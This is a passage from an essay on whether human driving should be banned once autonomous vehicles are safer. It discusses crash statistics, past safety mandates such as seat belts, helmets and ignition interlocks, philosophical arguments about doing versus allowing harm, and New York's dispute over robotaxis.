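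The same is true across a population. In Virginia Beach, 2.7% of the drivers who had not crashed had been drinking. If all of them had a blood alcohol level of .08, their drinking would have raised the average risk by 0.027 × 2.93, or about 0.08. The sober 97.3% would have added 0.973 × 0.68, or about 0.66, by driving instead of taking something as safe as a Waymo. By this count, sober driving would cause eight times as many avoidable crashes as drunk driving. The difference in deaths would be smaller, because so many fatal crashes involve alcohol.

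These totals matter to a consequentialist, but someone who cares about rights may object that a large total doesn't turn innocent acts into wrongs, and that the state may coerce only people who have done wrong. Bhargava and Berkey answer that every trip by AV reduces the risk to the people it passes, even though it hardly changes the total. Müller and Gogoll (2020), in *Should Manual Driving be (Eventually) Outlawed?*, use a thought experiment about a hand grenade to argue that the risks of traffic are not negligible, and that people don't accept such risks without some compensation. Today the compensation is presumably that everybody gets to travel by car. Once people could travel just as well in AVs, human drivers would offer nothing in return for the extra risk they impose.

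Müller and Gogoll also compare driving with burning fuel. The exhaust from one car does no noticeable harm to anyone, yet few people think the state wrongs a driver by limiting it. If adding up small risks were never legitimate, emission limits would be hard to justify too. The objection from rights does show that a large total risk isn't enough to justify a ban. Turner cites the philosopher Norcross's example of motorway speed limits, which society could lower drastically to save lives but doesn't, because people would lose too much convenience. The case for banning human driving is stronger than the case for very low speed limits only if AVs preserve what people want from cars.

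### Safer than the average driver, or than the best

A small share of drivers, many of them young or reckless, cause most fatal crashes. Sparrow and Howard point out that an AV could therefore be safer than the average driver without being safer than most drivers. Suppose nine drivers in ten have a risk of 0.5 and the tenth has a risk of 5.5, which makes the average 1. An AV with a risk of 0.8 beats the average, but nine of the ten would be safer driving themselves.

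Sparrow and Howard say that consequentialists would immediately introduce a self-driving car that is safer than the average driver but less safe than the best. Those who follow Kant in treating each person as an end might refuse to trade some people's safety for the lives the car would save. Sparrow and Howard expect the problem to be brief, because engineers who can build a car that beats the average driver will soon build one that beats the best. If the problem lasts, they think governments should reason as utilitarians about public health, because people would also die during the wait for a perfect machine.

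The consequentialist calculation is less simple than they suggest. Putting all ten people in AVs would reduce their combined risk from 10 to 8, but putting only the reckless one in an AV would reduce it to 5.3. While AVs are only a little safer than the average driver, utilitarians should prefer to ban only dangerous drivers. If an AV's risk is 0.32, which is Waymo's figure for police-reportable crashes, it is safer than all ten drivers, and a general ban reduces the total to 3.2, compared with 4.8 for a selective one. The case for a general ban therefore depends on evidence that AVs are safer than careful drivers. The insurance comparison with newer cars suggests that Waymo's are, on the streets where it operates, but nobody has tested them against the best drivers alone.

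### What people would lose

Anyone who already owns a car may find driving it much cheaper than buying an AV or paying for rides. Bhargava and Berkey accept this, and apply their test to each person and trip. An extra five dollars might be a modest cost for a long journey but not for a drive to the supermarket, and a rich person might be able to afford an AV that costs 25% more when a poor person could not. Some people could therefore keep driving for years after AVs went on sale without doing anything wrong. An immediate ban would leave people without reliable public transport unable to get to work. A writer in The Conversation who favours a ban suggests basing driverless taxi fares on ability to pay.

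Rural drivers have the strongest version of this complaint, because taxi companies have the least reason to serve the most sparsely populated areas. AVs could let many disabled people who cannot drive travel alone for the first time. Sparrow and Howard cite an estimate that AVs would increase total mileage by up to 14% as older people, disabled people and others without a licence began to use them. But a ban would harm someone who now drives a van fitted with a wheelchair ramp and hand controls, unless an AV with the same ramp could reach her home.

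Other losses are harder to measure. Seidman and Gaon (2020), in *A Future without Human Driving*, support phasing out human drivers but take seriously what would be lost. Cars have symbolic importance, and people express themselves by how they drive. They quote the Dutch psychologist D. J. van Lennep, who wrote, "I drive exactly the way I am." They also describe the road as an egalitarian place, where nearly everyone has to deal with all kinds of drivers, patient or aggressive, novice or experienced. Hillary Clinton is one of the few exceptions. She told a meeting of car dealers in 2014 that she had not driven for nearly two decades. A ban would also put everyone in the same position, as passengers, but they would have little contact with strangers.

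Bhargava and Berkey treat the lost pleasure of driving as a minor loss. Nobody would excuse a drunk driver because he had enjoyed the drinks, and people who love driving could still do it on private roads and racetracks. This seems right about pleasure, but driving on a track provides none of the everyday contact that Seidman and Gaon value. It also doesn't help people who are afraid of AVs, a fear that Verdict's columnist compares to fear of flying. Society lets nervous flyers travel by road, although it is more dangerous, because forcing them onto a plane would do them real harm. But they mostly put themselves at risk, while people who drive because they are afraid of AVs endanger others.

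Defenders of driving could go further and deny that riding in an AV is a substitute for driving. Turner considers a similar argument about tourism, that a perfect virtual-reality tour might not replace travel if being physically present is part of the point of going. Steering the car might likewise be part of the point of driving. This is plausible for a mountain road on a free afternoon, but much less so for the commute, which many people would be glad to sleep through.

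A ban could also make it harder to travel unobserved. Seidman and Gaon note that drivers have had some anonymity in their cars, at least while dashboard cameras and tracking devices were uncommon. Sparrow and Howard expect passengers to order AVs by dropping a pin on a phone app, and the cars to produce a great deal of data. Limits on what data companies may keep and with whom they may share it would meet part of this objection, but would not restore the option of leaving home without telling a company where one is going. Bhargava and Berkey count anything that sets back a person's interests as a cost, so by their test a serious loss of privacy could defeat the duty to switch.

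### Measures short of a full ban

Courts and insurers might discourage driving before any legislature forbade it. Sparrow and Howard imagine a person who switches off a car's autonomous system, takes the wheel and badly injures a pedestrian. The pedestrian could win a negligence suit by showing that the system was much less likely to crash. Victims could also sue manufacturers for offering manual control, arguing that it made the car unsafe. Insurance and hire cars would cost less for people who gave up the option of driving, and this alone might make human drivers rare.

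Pricing handles differences between drivers better than a ban does, because an insurer can charge a reckless driver far more than a careful one. People who care enough about driving can still pay to do it. However, a rich and reckless driver can also pay and go on endangering others, and compensation after a crash can't undo a death.

Sparrow and Howard expect governments to pass something milder than an outright ban. American cars were on average 11.4 years old in the figures they cite, so most would still need a driver long after AVs arrived. They think a law is more likely to require that new cars drive themselves and have no manual mode, or to forbid manual driving on public roads in cars that can drive themselves. They regret the long period of mixed traffic that would follow, partly because human drivers might learn to cut in front of AVs that always give way.

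Bhargava and Berkey similarly favour a ban on making and selling new conventional cars for use on public roads, while at first allowing sales of used ones. Until AVs cost as little as other cars, governments could offer tax credits for them, tax conventional cars or buy them back from their owners. Bhargava and Berkey caution against moving too fast, since scrapping cars that still work harms the environment and public money might save more lives if spent elsewhere.

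The Conversation's writer compares a ban on human driving to the rules against smoking in public places, which protect other people. The writer would set aside places where hobbyists could drive without endangering anyone else. Müller and Gogoll would also exclude human drivers from regular traffic, and they end with a proposal meant to reconcile the ban with many people's fondness for driving.

A ban could also start in a single city district, closed to human drivers but open to AVs. Many cities already keep cars out of their centres, as Seidman and Gaon note. A local ban would fit the evidence better than any national one, because the robotaxi record comes from city streets. If rides in the district cost no more than driving and were as easy to get, the ban could meet all four of Bhargava and Berkey's conditions long before a national ban could.

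## How seat belts, helmets and other safety mandates met objections from liberty

Turn indicators are an easy precedent for a driving ban because hardly anyone ever thought they threatened freedom. Mandates for seat belts, motorcycle helmets and several newer devices met much stronger resistance. Some survived it, but legislatures repealed or blocked others.

### The interlock that Congress banned

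The first federal attempt to make Americans wear seat belts used an ignition interlock instead of a fine. From August 1973, NHTSA required the device in new cars of the 1974 model year. The car would start only if the driver was seated and the belts were either latched or pulled out more than four inches. According to the National Academies' *Buckling Up* (2004), drivers had fooled earlier reminder systems by fastening the belt and tucking it behind the seat, or by tying a knot in it so it could not retract. Supporters hoped the interlock would prevent both.

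Drivers were furious about the seat-belt interlock. Jerry Mashaw, a Yale law professor who co-wrote a history of car-safety regulation, says Congress received more letters complaining about it than about the Saturday Night Massacre, when President Nixon had the Watergate prosecutor fired. In October 1974, fourteen months after the requirement began, Congress prohibited any safety standard that required or allowed an interlock. It also limited belt buzzers to the first eight seconds after a driver turned the key. In his *Statement on Signing the Motor Vehicle and School Bus Safety Amendments* (1974), President Ford noted that more than 56,000 people had died on the roads the year before and said the act would speed up efforts to reduce deaths.

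Congress dropped the limit on buzzers and the words "or allow" in 2012. Under the current version of *Nonuse of safety belts* in the U.S. Code, NHTSA still may not require carmakers to use an interlock.

### How belt laws succeeded

Ten years after Congress banned the interlock, New York passed the first state law requiring adults to wear belts. Similar bills met fierce opposition elsewhere. David Hollister, who introduced one in Michigan, received letters comparing him to dictators, according to Lemon Law Help, a law firm's website. Elizabeth Dole, then Secretary of Transportation, gave carmakers a reason to support such laws by ordering them to install airbags unless enough states required belts by April 1989. The carmakers lobbied state legislatures for belt laws, but the states missed her target, so the carmakers had to install airbags as well.

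About 11% of Americans wore seat belts in 1981 and 68% in 1997, according to *National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act*, an online compilation on road-safety law. NHTSA puts the figure for 2025 at 91.3%. The laws probably don't explain the whole increase, since New Hampshire, the only state that lets adults go without belts, had 75.5% use in 2024, according to The Crash Report, an anonymous road-safety site. Enforcement seems to matter, though, because the site reports that use is 5 to 10 percentage points higher in states where police may stop a driver just for not wearing a belt.

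NHTSA estimates that belts saved 14,955 lives in 2017. The National Safety Council gives a total of 374,276 for 1975 to 2017, the last year with an estimate. Such figures rest on how well belts protect people in a given crash. For front-seat occupants of cars, belts reduce the risk of death by 45%, so if 55 belted people die, about 100 would have died without belts. With D deaths among belted people and an effectiveness of e, the number of lives saved is

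D × e ÷ (1 − e).

The total includes people who would have worn belts without any law. The formula also takes the crashes as given, so it cannot show whether belts led anyone to drive worse.

### Why many states repealed their helmet laws

States adopted motorcycle helmet laws before seat belt laws. Under a 1966 act, states risked losing federal highway money if they did not require motorcyclists to wear helmets, and by 1975 nearly every state did. Riders organized against the laws in groups such as ABATE, whose name originally stood for A Brotherhood Against Totalitarian Enactments. Congress removed the funding penalty in 1976, and within about four years more than half the states had repealed their laws or limited them to young riders. By 2024, only 17 states and the District of Columbia required every rider to wear a helmet.

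*The Repeal of Helmet Use Laws and Increased Motorcyclist Mortality* (Watson, Zador and Wilks, 1980) compared states that had repealed or weakened their helmet laws with similar states that had kept them, and found that rider deaths typically rose by almost 40% after a repeal. Some of the increase could reflect extra riding, since people who dislike helmets may ride more once they can leave them off. NHTSA estimates that helmets saved 1,872 lives in 2017 and would have saved another 749 if every rider had worn one. Texas and Louisiana restored their laws for all riders in the 1980s and dropped them again in the 1990s.

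### Paternalism and costs to others

Seat belts and helmets mainly protect the people who wear them, so Mill's harm principle seems to rule out requiring adults to use them. A Michigan court accepted this argument in 1968 and struck down the state's helmet law, although most courts upheld such laws.

Some defenders admitted that the laws were paternalistic but thought them justified, because fastening a belt takes a second and leaving it off can be fatal. Many people who rode without belts forgot them or didn't expect to crash, rather than deciding to run the risk, so a law that got them to buckle up served aims they already had. This argument is persuasive for belts, which most people kept wearing once they had the habit, but less so for a motorcyclist who knows the risk and still prefers to ride without a helmet.

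Other defenders denied that the risk was purely personal. In *Simon v. Sargent* (1972), a federal court in Massachusetts upheld the state's helmet law, reasoning that society has to pick the injured rider up off the road, treat him and perhaps support him afterwards. An unbelted passenger can also crush someone else in the car. But mountaineers and smokers use public hospitals too, so if treatment costs justified coercion, the state could regulate much of private life. Helmets also may not save public money, because some of the riders they save need long and expensive care.

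### Whether protected drivers take more risks

The economist Sam Peltzman raised a different objection in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975). A driver who is less likely to die in a crash has less reason to avoid one, so she may drive faster or pay less attention. Economists call this risk compensation. Engineering studies at the time implied that road deaths would be 20% higher without the safety devices that federal rules required. Peltzman found that drivers' behaviour and other offsetting effects had cancelled nearly all of this benefit. Some of his data suggested that the rules had saved people in cars but led to more pedestrian deaths. If so, a belt law would shift risk onto people who never agreed to it, which would be a further reason to oppose it under Mill's principle.

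Belted drivers would have to become much more careless to cancel out their own protection. If a belt cuts the risk of death in a crash by 45%, equally severe crashes would have to become about 1.8 times as common (1 ÷ 0.55). Belts don't protect pedestrians, though, so any increase in crashes would leave them worse off.

Later researchers have mostly found a much smaller effect. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities*, compared belt use and deaths across the states over time. They found that belts reduced total deaths, and they found no significant evidence that belted drivers became careless. Sobel and Nesbit (2007), in *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly*, found that NASCAR racers drove more recklessly as their cars became safer, but not enough to cancel the benefit.

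Cohen and Einav also found that belts saved fewer lives than NHTSA's figures implied, possibly because careful people are the first to comply with belt laws. NHTSA found that 48% of vehicle occupants killed in 2024 were not wearing belts. Only about 9% of people travel without one, so the unbelted died at roughly ten times the rate of the belted. Going without a belt only about doubles a person's risk of death in a crash, so most of the gap presumably comes from unbelted people having more frequent or more violent crashes. A mandate for automated cars could have the same weakness if the most dangerous drivers were the last to comply.

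Risk compensation may matter more for devices that drivers come to rely on. A driver who trusts her car to brake might look at her phone. The problem mostly disappears in a fully automated car, because there is no driver to become careless.

### Automatic braking and speed assistance

Automatic emergency braking uses sensors such as cameras and radar to detect an imminent collision, and brakes if the driver hasn't. Twenty carmakers voluntarily agreed in 2016 to fit it, and by the end of 2023 at least 95% of their vehicles had it, according to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*. The US dispute is over how well the braking must work. Under the standard NHTSA issued in May 2024, a car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph and detect pedestrians by day and in the dark, according to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for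 FMVSS 127*. NHTSA estimated that the standard would save at least 360 lives and cost $354 million a year.

The carmakers' trade group went to court in January 2025 to block the automatic emergency braking standard, and the case is still pending. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline from September 2029 to September 2031. In its announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, the agency says that cars from the 2025 model year had trouble avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. It also asked for data on cars that brake for no reason. The 2029 deadline stands until the agency adopts the change.

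Liberty hardly comes up in this dispute. John Bozzella, who heads the trade group, says the standard would make cars unpredictable and frustrate drivers. Truck drivers, who face a separate proposal, have similar worries. Land Line's *The case for pumping the brakes on truck mandates* describes a truck that jackknifed on a snowy Michigan highway after its emergency brakes came on by mistake. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026), which supports the standard, points out that carmakers already had more than five years to comply. It calls the delay "particularly confounding" when the government is speeding up the approval of autonomous vehicles, which also depend on automatic braking.

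The European Union has required all new cars and vans to have emergency braking that detects pedestrians and cyclists since 7 July 2026, as The Brussels Times' *EU imposes sweeping car safety upgrades, eyes zero road deaths by 2050* (2026) reports. Since July 2024, every new car there has also needed intelligent speed assistance, which works out the speed limit from road signs and GPS data. According to Vezess' *Döntött az EU* (2026), it comes on whenever the car starts and warns a speeding driver with a sound or by making the accelerator harder to press. The driver can push through the resistance or switch the system off for that trip, so she still decides how fast to drive.

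Even so, drivers find the speed warning annoying. AutoWeek's *Vanaf dit jaar houden nieuwe auto’s je verplicht in de gaten* (2026) complains that many cars misread the limit and that the beeping starts at 1 km/h over it. It adds that, according to the EU, tests show that people do slow down.

### A car that refuses to start for a drunk driver

In 2021 Congress ordered NHTSA to require technology in new cars that detects an impaired driver, or one over the legal alcohol limit, and prevents or limits driving. The technology must be passive, which NHTSA takes to mean that the driver doesn't have to do anything, such as blow into a tube. The final rule was due in November 2024, but the law allows an extension of up to three years. NHTSA has not yet issued the rule, as Fix noted in October (*KILL-SWITCH UPDATE*, 2026).

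Opponents call the device a kill switch. Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman, said the dashboard could become a driver's judge, jury and executioner. He imagined a mother whose car classes her as impaired and shuts down after she swerves to avoid a neighbour's pet in a snowstorm. In January 2026 the House voted 268 to 164 against his attempt to defund the rule, according to The Independent's *Federal law would stop the cars of drunk or impaired drivers*. Blaze Media's *A federal 'kill switch' for your car is coming* (2026) objects that the law guarantees no appeal or human review. It adds that the device would treat every driver as a suspect, unlike the alcohol interlocks that convicted drivers already have to use.

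Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD), which campaigned for the law, replies in its *HALT Fact Sheet* (2025) that the device is not a tool for law enforcement, and says it opposes any system that collects, stores or sells driver data. This partly answers the fear of surveillance, but doesn't address the concern that a sober driver's car might not start.

Technology that stops drunk people from driving could also stop many sober ones. NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), a report to Congress, calls the current error rate near the legal limit unacceptably high and says the agency knows of no technology claimed to come close to 99.9% accuracy. NHTSA cites estimates of 227 billion car trips a year in the United States and 127 million episodes of alcohol-impaired driving, so about one trip in 1,800 involves a drunk driver. Even if every car had a device that correctly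 judged 99.9% of both drunk and sober drivers, the devices would stop about 127 million drunk trips a year and 227 million sober ones, so nearly two-thirds of the stops would be wrongful. A sober person who drove twice a day could expect a wrongful stop about every 16 months. NHTSA's own figure is lower, at "millions to tens of millions" of errors a year, which might fit the early years, when few cars would have the device.

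A consequentialist might still accept those errors. NHTSA estimates that deaths from alcohol-impaired driving cost society about $165 billion in 2023. If the device prevented all of those deaths, it would be worth having as long as the average wrongful stop did less than about $730 worth of harm. Being late for work usually does less harm than that. But at 99% accuracy the threshold falls to about $73, and some stops would strand people in dangerous places. The calculation leaves out the injuries the device would prevent and its price, which MADD estimates would start at $150 to $200 per car for a breath-based system.

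### How far the precedent reaches

These measures differ in how much they take out of the driver's hands:

| Measure | Decision it takes from the driver | Can the driver override it? | Legal status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seat belt | None about driving | She can leave it off and risk a fine | Compulsory for adults in 49 states |
| Belt interlock | Whether to set off unbelted | No | NHTSA may not require it |
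| Emergency braking | When to brake, just before a crash | Depends on the system | Compulsory in new EU cars; US standard due in 2029, with a proposal for 2031 |
| EU speed assistance | None, unless she accepts its limit | Yes | Compulsory in new EU cars |
| Impaired-driving technology | Whether to drive on a given trip | NHTSA has not decided | Congress ordered a US rule; none issued |
| Automated-driving mandate | All of them, except where to go | No | Only a proposal |

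A seat belt limits the harm from a crash and leaves all the driving to the driver. A speed limiter without an override would take away one decision, and an automated-driving mandate would take away nearly all of them. Public acceptance of seat belts is therefore weak evidence that people would or should accept a ban on human driving.

But the case for a ban on human driving is stronger than the case for belt laws was. Supporters of belt laws had to defend paternalism or appeal to hospital bills, whereas supporters of a ban can point to the pedestrians and other motorists whom drivers endanger. If protecting people from risks they chose justified a small loss of liberty, protecting third parties should certainly justify one too. However, belt laws don't establish how large a loss third-party risk justifies, and some people would lose a great deal by giving up driving.

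Speed limiters and impaired-driving devices also reduce the risk to other people, but they mostly remove choices that the law already forbids. Nobody has a right to drive drunk, so a device that detected impairment without error would take away nothing a driver was entitled to. A ban on human driving would take a lawful choice from sober and careful people. The closest precedent for such a ban is drunk-driving law, as Sparrow and Howard's comparison suggests, but that law lets the same person drive once sober.

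American regulators are not close to such a mandate. In June 2026 NHTSA proposed letting carmakers leave the brake pedal out of automated cars without driving controls. Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes this as an option for manufacturers, and cars with a human driver would keep their pedals.

### Why some mandates failed

The amount of liberty at stake does not explain which mandates failed. The seat belt interlock required people to buckle up, just as the belt laws that succeeded ten years later did, and helmet laws don't take away any driving decisions.

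Enforcement probably explains much of the difference between the interlock and the belt laws. The interlock enforced the rule every time a driver started the car, whereas under a belt law she can forget her belt on a short trip, or refuse it on principle and pay the fine. Belt laws also allowed gradual enforcement, and in 15 states police still may not stop a driver solely for not wearing a belt.

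This cannot explain the helmet repeals, because riders could disobey those laws too. Motorcyclists were a small group who cared intensely about the issue, while most voters never rode and had little reason to defend the laws. Once Congress stopped threatening to withhold money, state legislators had little to lose by repealing them. The rise in deaths did not persuade most legislators to restore the laws, so a mandate can be repealed even when it saves lives.

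The newer devices have stalled mainly because of doubts about whether they work. The House did not defund the impaired-driving rule despite talk of a kill switch, but NHTSA still has no sensor accurate enough to require. Better engineering could remove that obstacle for both this device and automated cars. It would do less to win over people who love driving. A car without a steering wheel would constrain them on every trip, as the interlock did, and they might organize as the motorcyclists did.

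## Whether delaying a safer machine is doing harm or allowing it

Some governments keep driverless cars off their roads. If those cars are safer than human drivers, some people will die during the delay who would have survived if the cars had been allowed. A government that causes the delay may be harming those people, or it may only be failing to save them. Many philosophers think failing to save people is easier to justify than harming them.

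### RAND's estimate of the cost of waiting

In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the American research organization RAND estimated the harm from such a delay. They compared letting consumers use automated cars once these are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer.

In the documentation for their model, Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, explain that it doesn't predict how fast the cars will spread or improve. The user has to supply those assumptions, along with others about how much people will travel and how safe ordinary cars will become. The model then works out the number of deaths each year with and without automated cars. If total travel stays the same, the lives saved in a year come to

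Ms(h − a),

where M is the number of miles driven, s is the share that automated cars drive, and h and a are the death rates per mile for human drivers and automated cars. With 36,640 deaths a year, as in 2025, cars that were 10% safer and covered 5% of the miles would save about 180 people. Cars that were 90% safer and covered 80% of the miles would save about 26,000. Most of the benefit therefore comes long after the cars go on sale, and an early start matters mainly because it brings that period forward.

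RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) gives two examples. In the first, cars that are 10% safer go on sale in 2020, become about 90% safer by 2035 and cover 80% of American mileage after 40 years. They save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the second, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. Drivers then switch faster, reaching 80% of mileage in 30 years, but the cars save only 580,000 lives by 2070. Waiting therefore means 520,000 more deaths, or about 10,400 a year. In the second example the cars become nearly perfect only five years later, so most of the additional deaths must come from the 20 years when nobody can buy one.

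The researchers ran 500 scenarios, and the early start saved more lives over the long term in all of them. They found that waiting could save nearly as many lives only if the cars improved quickly without being widely used, which they thought implausible because the software learns from miles on the road. Kalra's spouse was then president of Nuro, a company developing autonomous vehicles. RAND says that neither he nor the companies he had worked for influenced the report.

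Kalra and Groves wrote before any wide deployment. Since then, Waymo's cars have done something close to what the two thought implausible by becoming much safer than human drivers while covering less than 0.01% of the miles Americans drive in a year. This weakens the case for selling cars that barely beat the average driver, a benchmark that, as Goodall (2021) points out, includes both drunk and sober drivers. But Waymo's record makes delay harder to defend on streets like those where its cars already run.

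Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017) quotes the researchers' conclusion that "a middle ground" might save the most lives. Even then, they didn't recommend approving every car that beat the average. Kalra feared that one crash could cause a backlash large enough to stop the whole industry, which would lead to more deaths than a moderate delay.

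### The dispute in New York

New York requires a licensed driver to keep at least one hand on the wheel, which rules out driverless taxis, according to Newsmax's *New York Gov. Hochul Pulls Plug on Robotaxi Expansion* (2026). In January 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed letting companies apply to run them outside New York City. She withdrew the plan in February, after taxi and rideshare drivers' groups opposed it.

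State Senator Luis Sepulveda introduced a bill to prohibit robotaxis explicitly. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the vehicle and traffic law* (2026) would require every automated vehicle for hire to have a human driver behind the wheel, "engaged in the task of driving". The bill went to the transportation committee on 27 January, and the legislation tracker BillTrack50 (2026) shows no action since. The same committee also has a bill that would allow fully autonomous cars with no driver (New York State Senate, 2025). In September, Jefferson's *Waymo-Backed Group Wrangles Big Names to Sell Albany on Self-Driving Cars* (2026) reported that no company had approval to run a driverless service anywhere in the state.

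Sepulveda's main concern is jobs. He told the libertarian magazine Reason that robotaxis would put more than 100,000 people out of work almost overnight. His co-sponsor, Assembly Member Karines Reyes, also doubts that the cars are safe, and told Streetsblog Empire State's *Bill Watch* that driving is one of the things "that should be left to human judgment". The columnist who interviewed Sepulveda for Reason's *The War on Self-Driving Cars Will Kill People* replied that politicians who slow the arrival of self-driving cars "have blood on their hands". He also compared deaths caused by human drivers with those caused by serial killers.

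The comparison with serial killers treats the legislators as killers. A milder version of the charge would be that they are letting people die.

### Foot's two rescues

In *Killing and Letting Die*, the philosopher Philippa Foot illustrates the difference between doing harm and allowing it with two stories about rescuers hurrying in a jeep to save five people from the incoming tide. In Rescue I, they hear of another person in danger elsewhere and leave him to die because they cannot reach both places in time. In Rescue II, a man is trapped on the narrow road to the beach, and they can save the five only by driving over him. In both stories, one person dies if the rescuers save the five, yet most people think they may leave the man in Rescue I but may not drive over the man in Rescue II.

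Foot explains this by asking where the fatal sequence of events came from. Someone who starts the sequence, or keeps it going when it would otherwise have stopped, is the agent of the harm, while someone who lets an existing sequence run its course only allows the harm. People have a right not to be interfered with and sometimes a right to be helped, and Foot thinks interfering is usually harder to justify than withholding help.

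Warren Quinn instead draws the line by whether an agent's most direct contribution to the harm is an action or a failure to act, but he agrees about the rights. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, he argues that if others could kill you whenever they stood to gain more than you would lose, your body wouldn't really belong to you.

Shelly Kagan, who is sceptical of the distinction, has shown how hard it is to define. He gives a counterexample to the test that a person does harm if the victim would have been fine had that person never existed. A new king refuses food to his starving younger brother, who would have inherited the throne and lived if the king had never been born, yet the king has only let him die. A test based on what would have happened if the agent had behaved differently also fails. It turns every case of allowing harm into a case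 of doing it, because somebody who watches a swimmer drown could have behaved differently too. These objections defeat the simple tests, which would be useless for judging a government anyway, since without a government there might be no roads. They don't obviously defeat Foot's account, which depends on how the agent is connected to the events that kill the victim.

### The driver, the regulator and the legislature

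A driver who hits a pedestrian does harm, even if she never intended it, because she starts the sequence of events that kills him. So the case against driving doesn't depend on Singer's duty to rescue.

A regulator who has not yet approved a safer car seems only to be allowing the deaths that human drivers cause. The legal scholars Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule deny that governments can use this excuse. They argue that a state always chooses between packages of policies, so if it knowingly picks the one with more deaths, it is as involved in those deaths as in an execution. In *Doing, Allowing, and the State*, the philosopher Adam Hosein replies that although the state does a lot under both packages, it doesn't follow that it harms people under both. A state that jails murderers instead of executing them does not kill the victims whom executions might have saved.

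Hosein's reply seems right, but it doesn't excuse the regulator. Foot accepts that leaving a child to drown in the bath can be as bad as holding him under, because adults owe children special care. Keeping roads safe is a transport regulator's job, so she owes road users more than a stranger does. Quinn adds that being easier to justify doesn't make an act less bad when it is unjustified. The police need less reason than a neighbour to enter someone's house, but an unjustified police break-in is at least as bad as a neighbour's. A regulator who ignored a good application for years could therefore deserve as much blame as someone who did harm.

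A regulator who delays driverless cars has a justification while she is gathering evidence, but people disagree about how much she needs. Schneier, in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, quotes a neurosurgeon who compares robotaxis to a treatment that works so well that doctors end the trial early and stop giving patients the placebo. He also quotes a critic who says that a drug trial with as many deaths as automated cars have caused would surely have been stopped. That comparison is misleading because people who monitor drug trials compare deaths among patients who got the drug with deaths among those who didn't. Schneier also cites a 2016 paper which calculated that proving a car's reliability could take hundreds of millions of miles of driving, and sometimes hundreds of billions. If a regulator demanded proof about deaths before allowing any driverless cars, no company could supply it. New York can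 use the results from Phoenix and San Francisco only because officials there allowed the cars on weaker evidence.

A legislature that forbids the service goes further than a regulator who is slow to approve it. Suppose somebody in Foot's first story locks a gate across the road to the beach, and the jeep can't get through. He didn't start the tide, but he stopped rescuers who would have saved the five people from it. This fits Foot's description of keeping a fatal sequence going, which she counts as doing harm. Similarly, Waymo wants to offer rides in New York at its own expense, and the law prevents it.

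McMahan (1993), in *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid*, proposes a rule for a related problem. A person who removes protection kills if the protection was already complete and working by itself, but only lets someone die if it still needed further contributions from him. By this test, a legislator could say that New York has never had robotaxis to remove. However, the further effort would have to come from Waymo, so he is more like someone who turns other donors away than a donor who stops giving.

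Sepulveda's bill is also closer to doing harm than an ordinary refusal because it would require a person to drive. If a taxi driver then killed a pedestrian whom a robotaxi would have avoided, he would have been at the wheel partly because the law required it. The existing rule about keeping a hand on the wheel already requires this, so the bill would cause no additional deaths until the state repealed that rule. But that is a poor excuse for supporting the bill. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an assassin shoots a man whom a second assassin would otherwise have shot immediately, and nobody doubts that the first assassin killed him.

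The comparison with a blocked rescue is weaker in other respects, because robotaxis use public roads, which a state is entitled to regulate, and they also endanger people. If the rescuers were about to drive over the man in Rescue II, a police officer who locked the gate would be protecting him. Whether New York resembles that officer depends on whether robotaxis would kill people who would otherwise have lived.

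Given the evidence from other cities, permanently forbidding robotaxis seems closer to blocking a rescue than to failing to attempt one. Calling it murder is still wrong, because the legislators don't intend anyone's death and may sincerely doubt the safety figures. But protecting jobs is a weak reason to block a rescue when the state could protect drivers' incomes in other ways. Sepulveda has said he would be open to job training for displaced drivers and that Waymo should pay for the disruption.

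### Victims whom people hear about

When his interviewer cited the statistics, Sepulveda answered that a Waymo had struck a child in California. The economist Thomas Schelling described in 1968 why such cases are powerful. He wrote that if a six-year-old girl needs thousands of dollars for an operation, people will send in their small change to save her, but if they read that hospitals will deteriorate without a sales tax and slightly more patients will die, hardly anyone will care. The girl is an identified life, while the patients are statistical lives. In a Los Angeles Times column, the economist Veronique de Rugy describes a statistical life in Los Angeles, a woman who will get home this year because of a driverless car, without knowing that she was in danger and without anyone learning her name.

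A single death can draw a stronger response than thousands of others. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and the employee meant to be watching the road had been looking at her phone. Federal investigators found that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber stopped its road tests for nine months and sold the self-driving division in 2020. More than 6,000 other pedestrians died on American roads in 2018 without any comparable response.

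In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her too, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. She survived. News reports didn't name her, but her story made her an identified victim. California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later, and in December 2024 Cruise's owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business.

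Uber's test cars had driven only a few million miles, and human drivers kill someone about once every 90 million miles, so nobody had good evidence that Uber's system was safer. California officials accused Cruise of failing to tell them about the dragging, and a regulator can't rely on the safety record of a company that hides crashes. It is therefore too simple to say that sympathy for one person destroyed a safer technology in either case.

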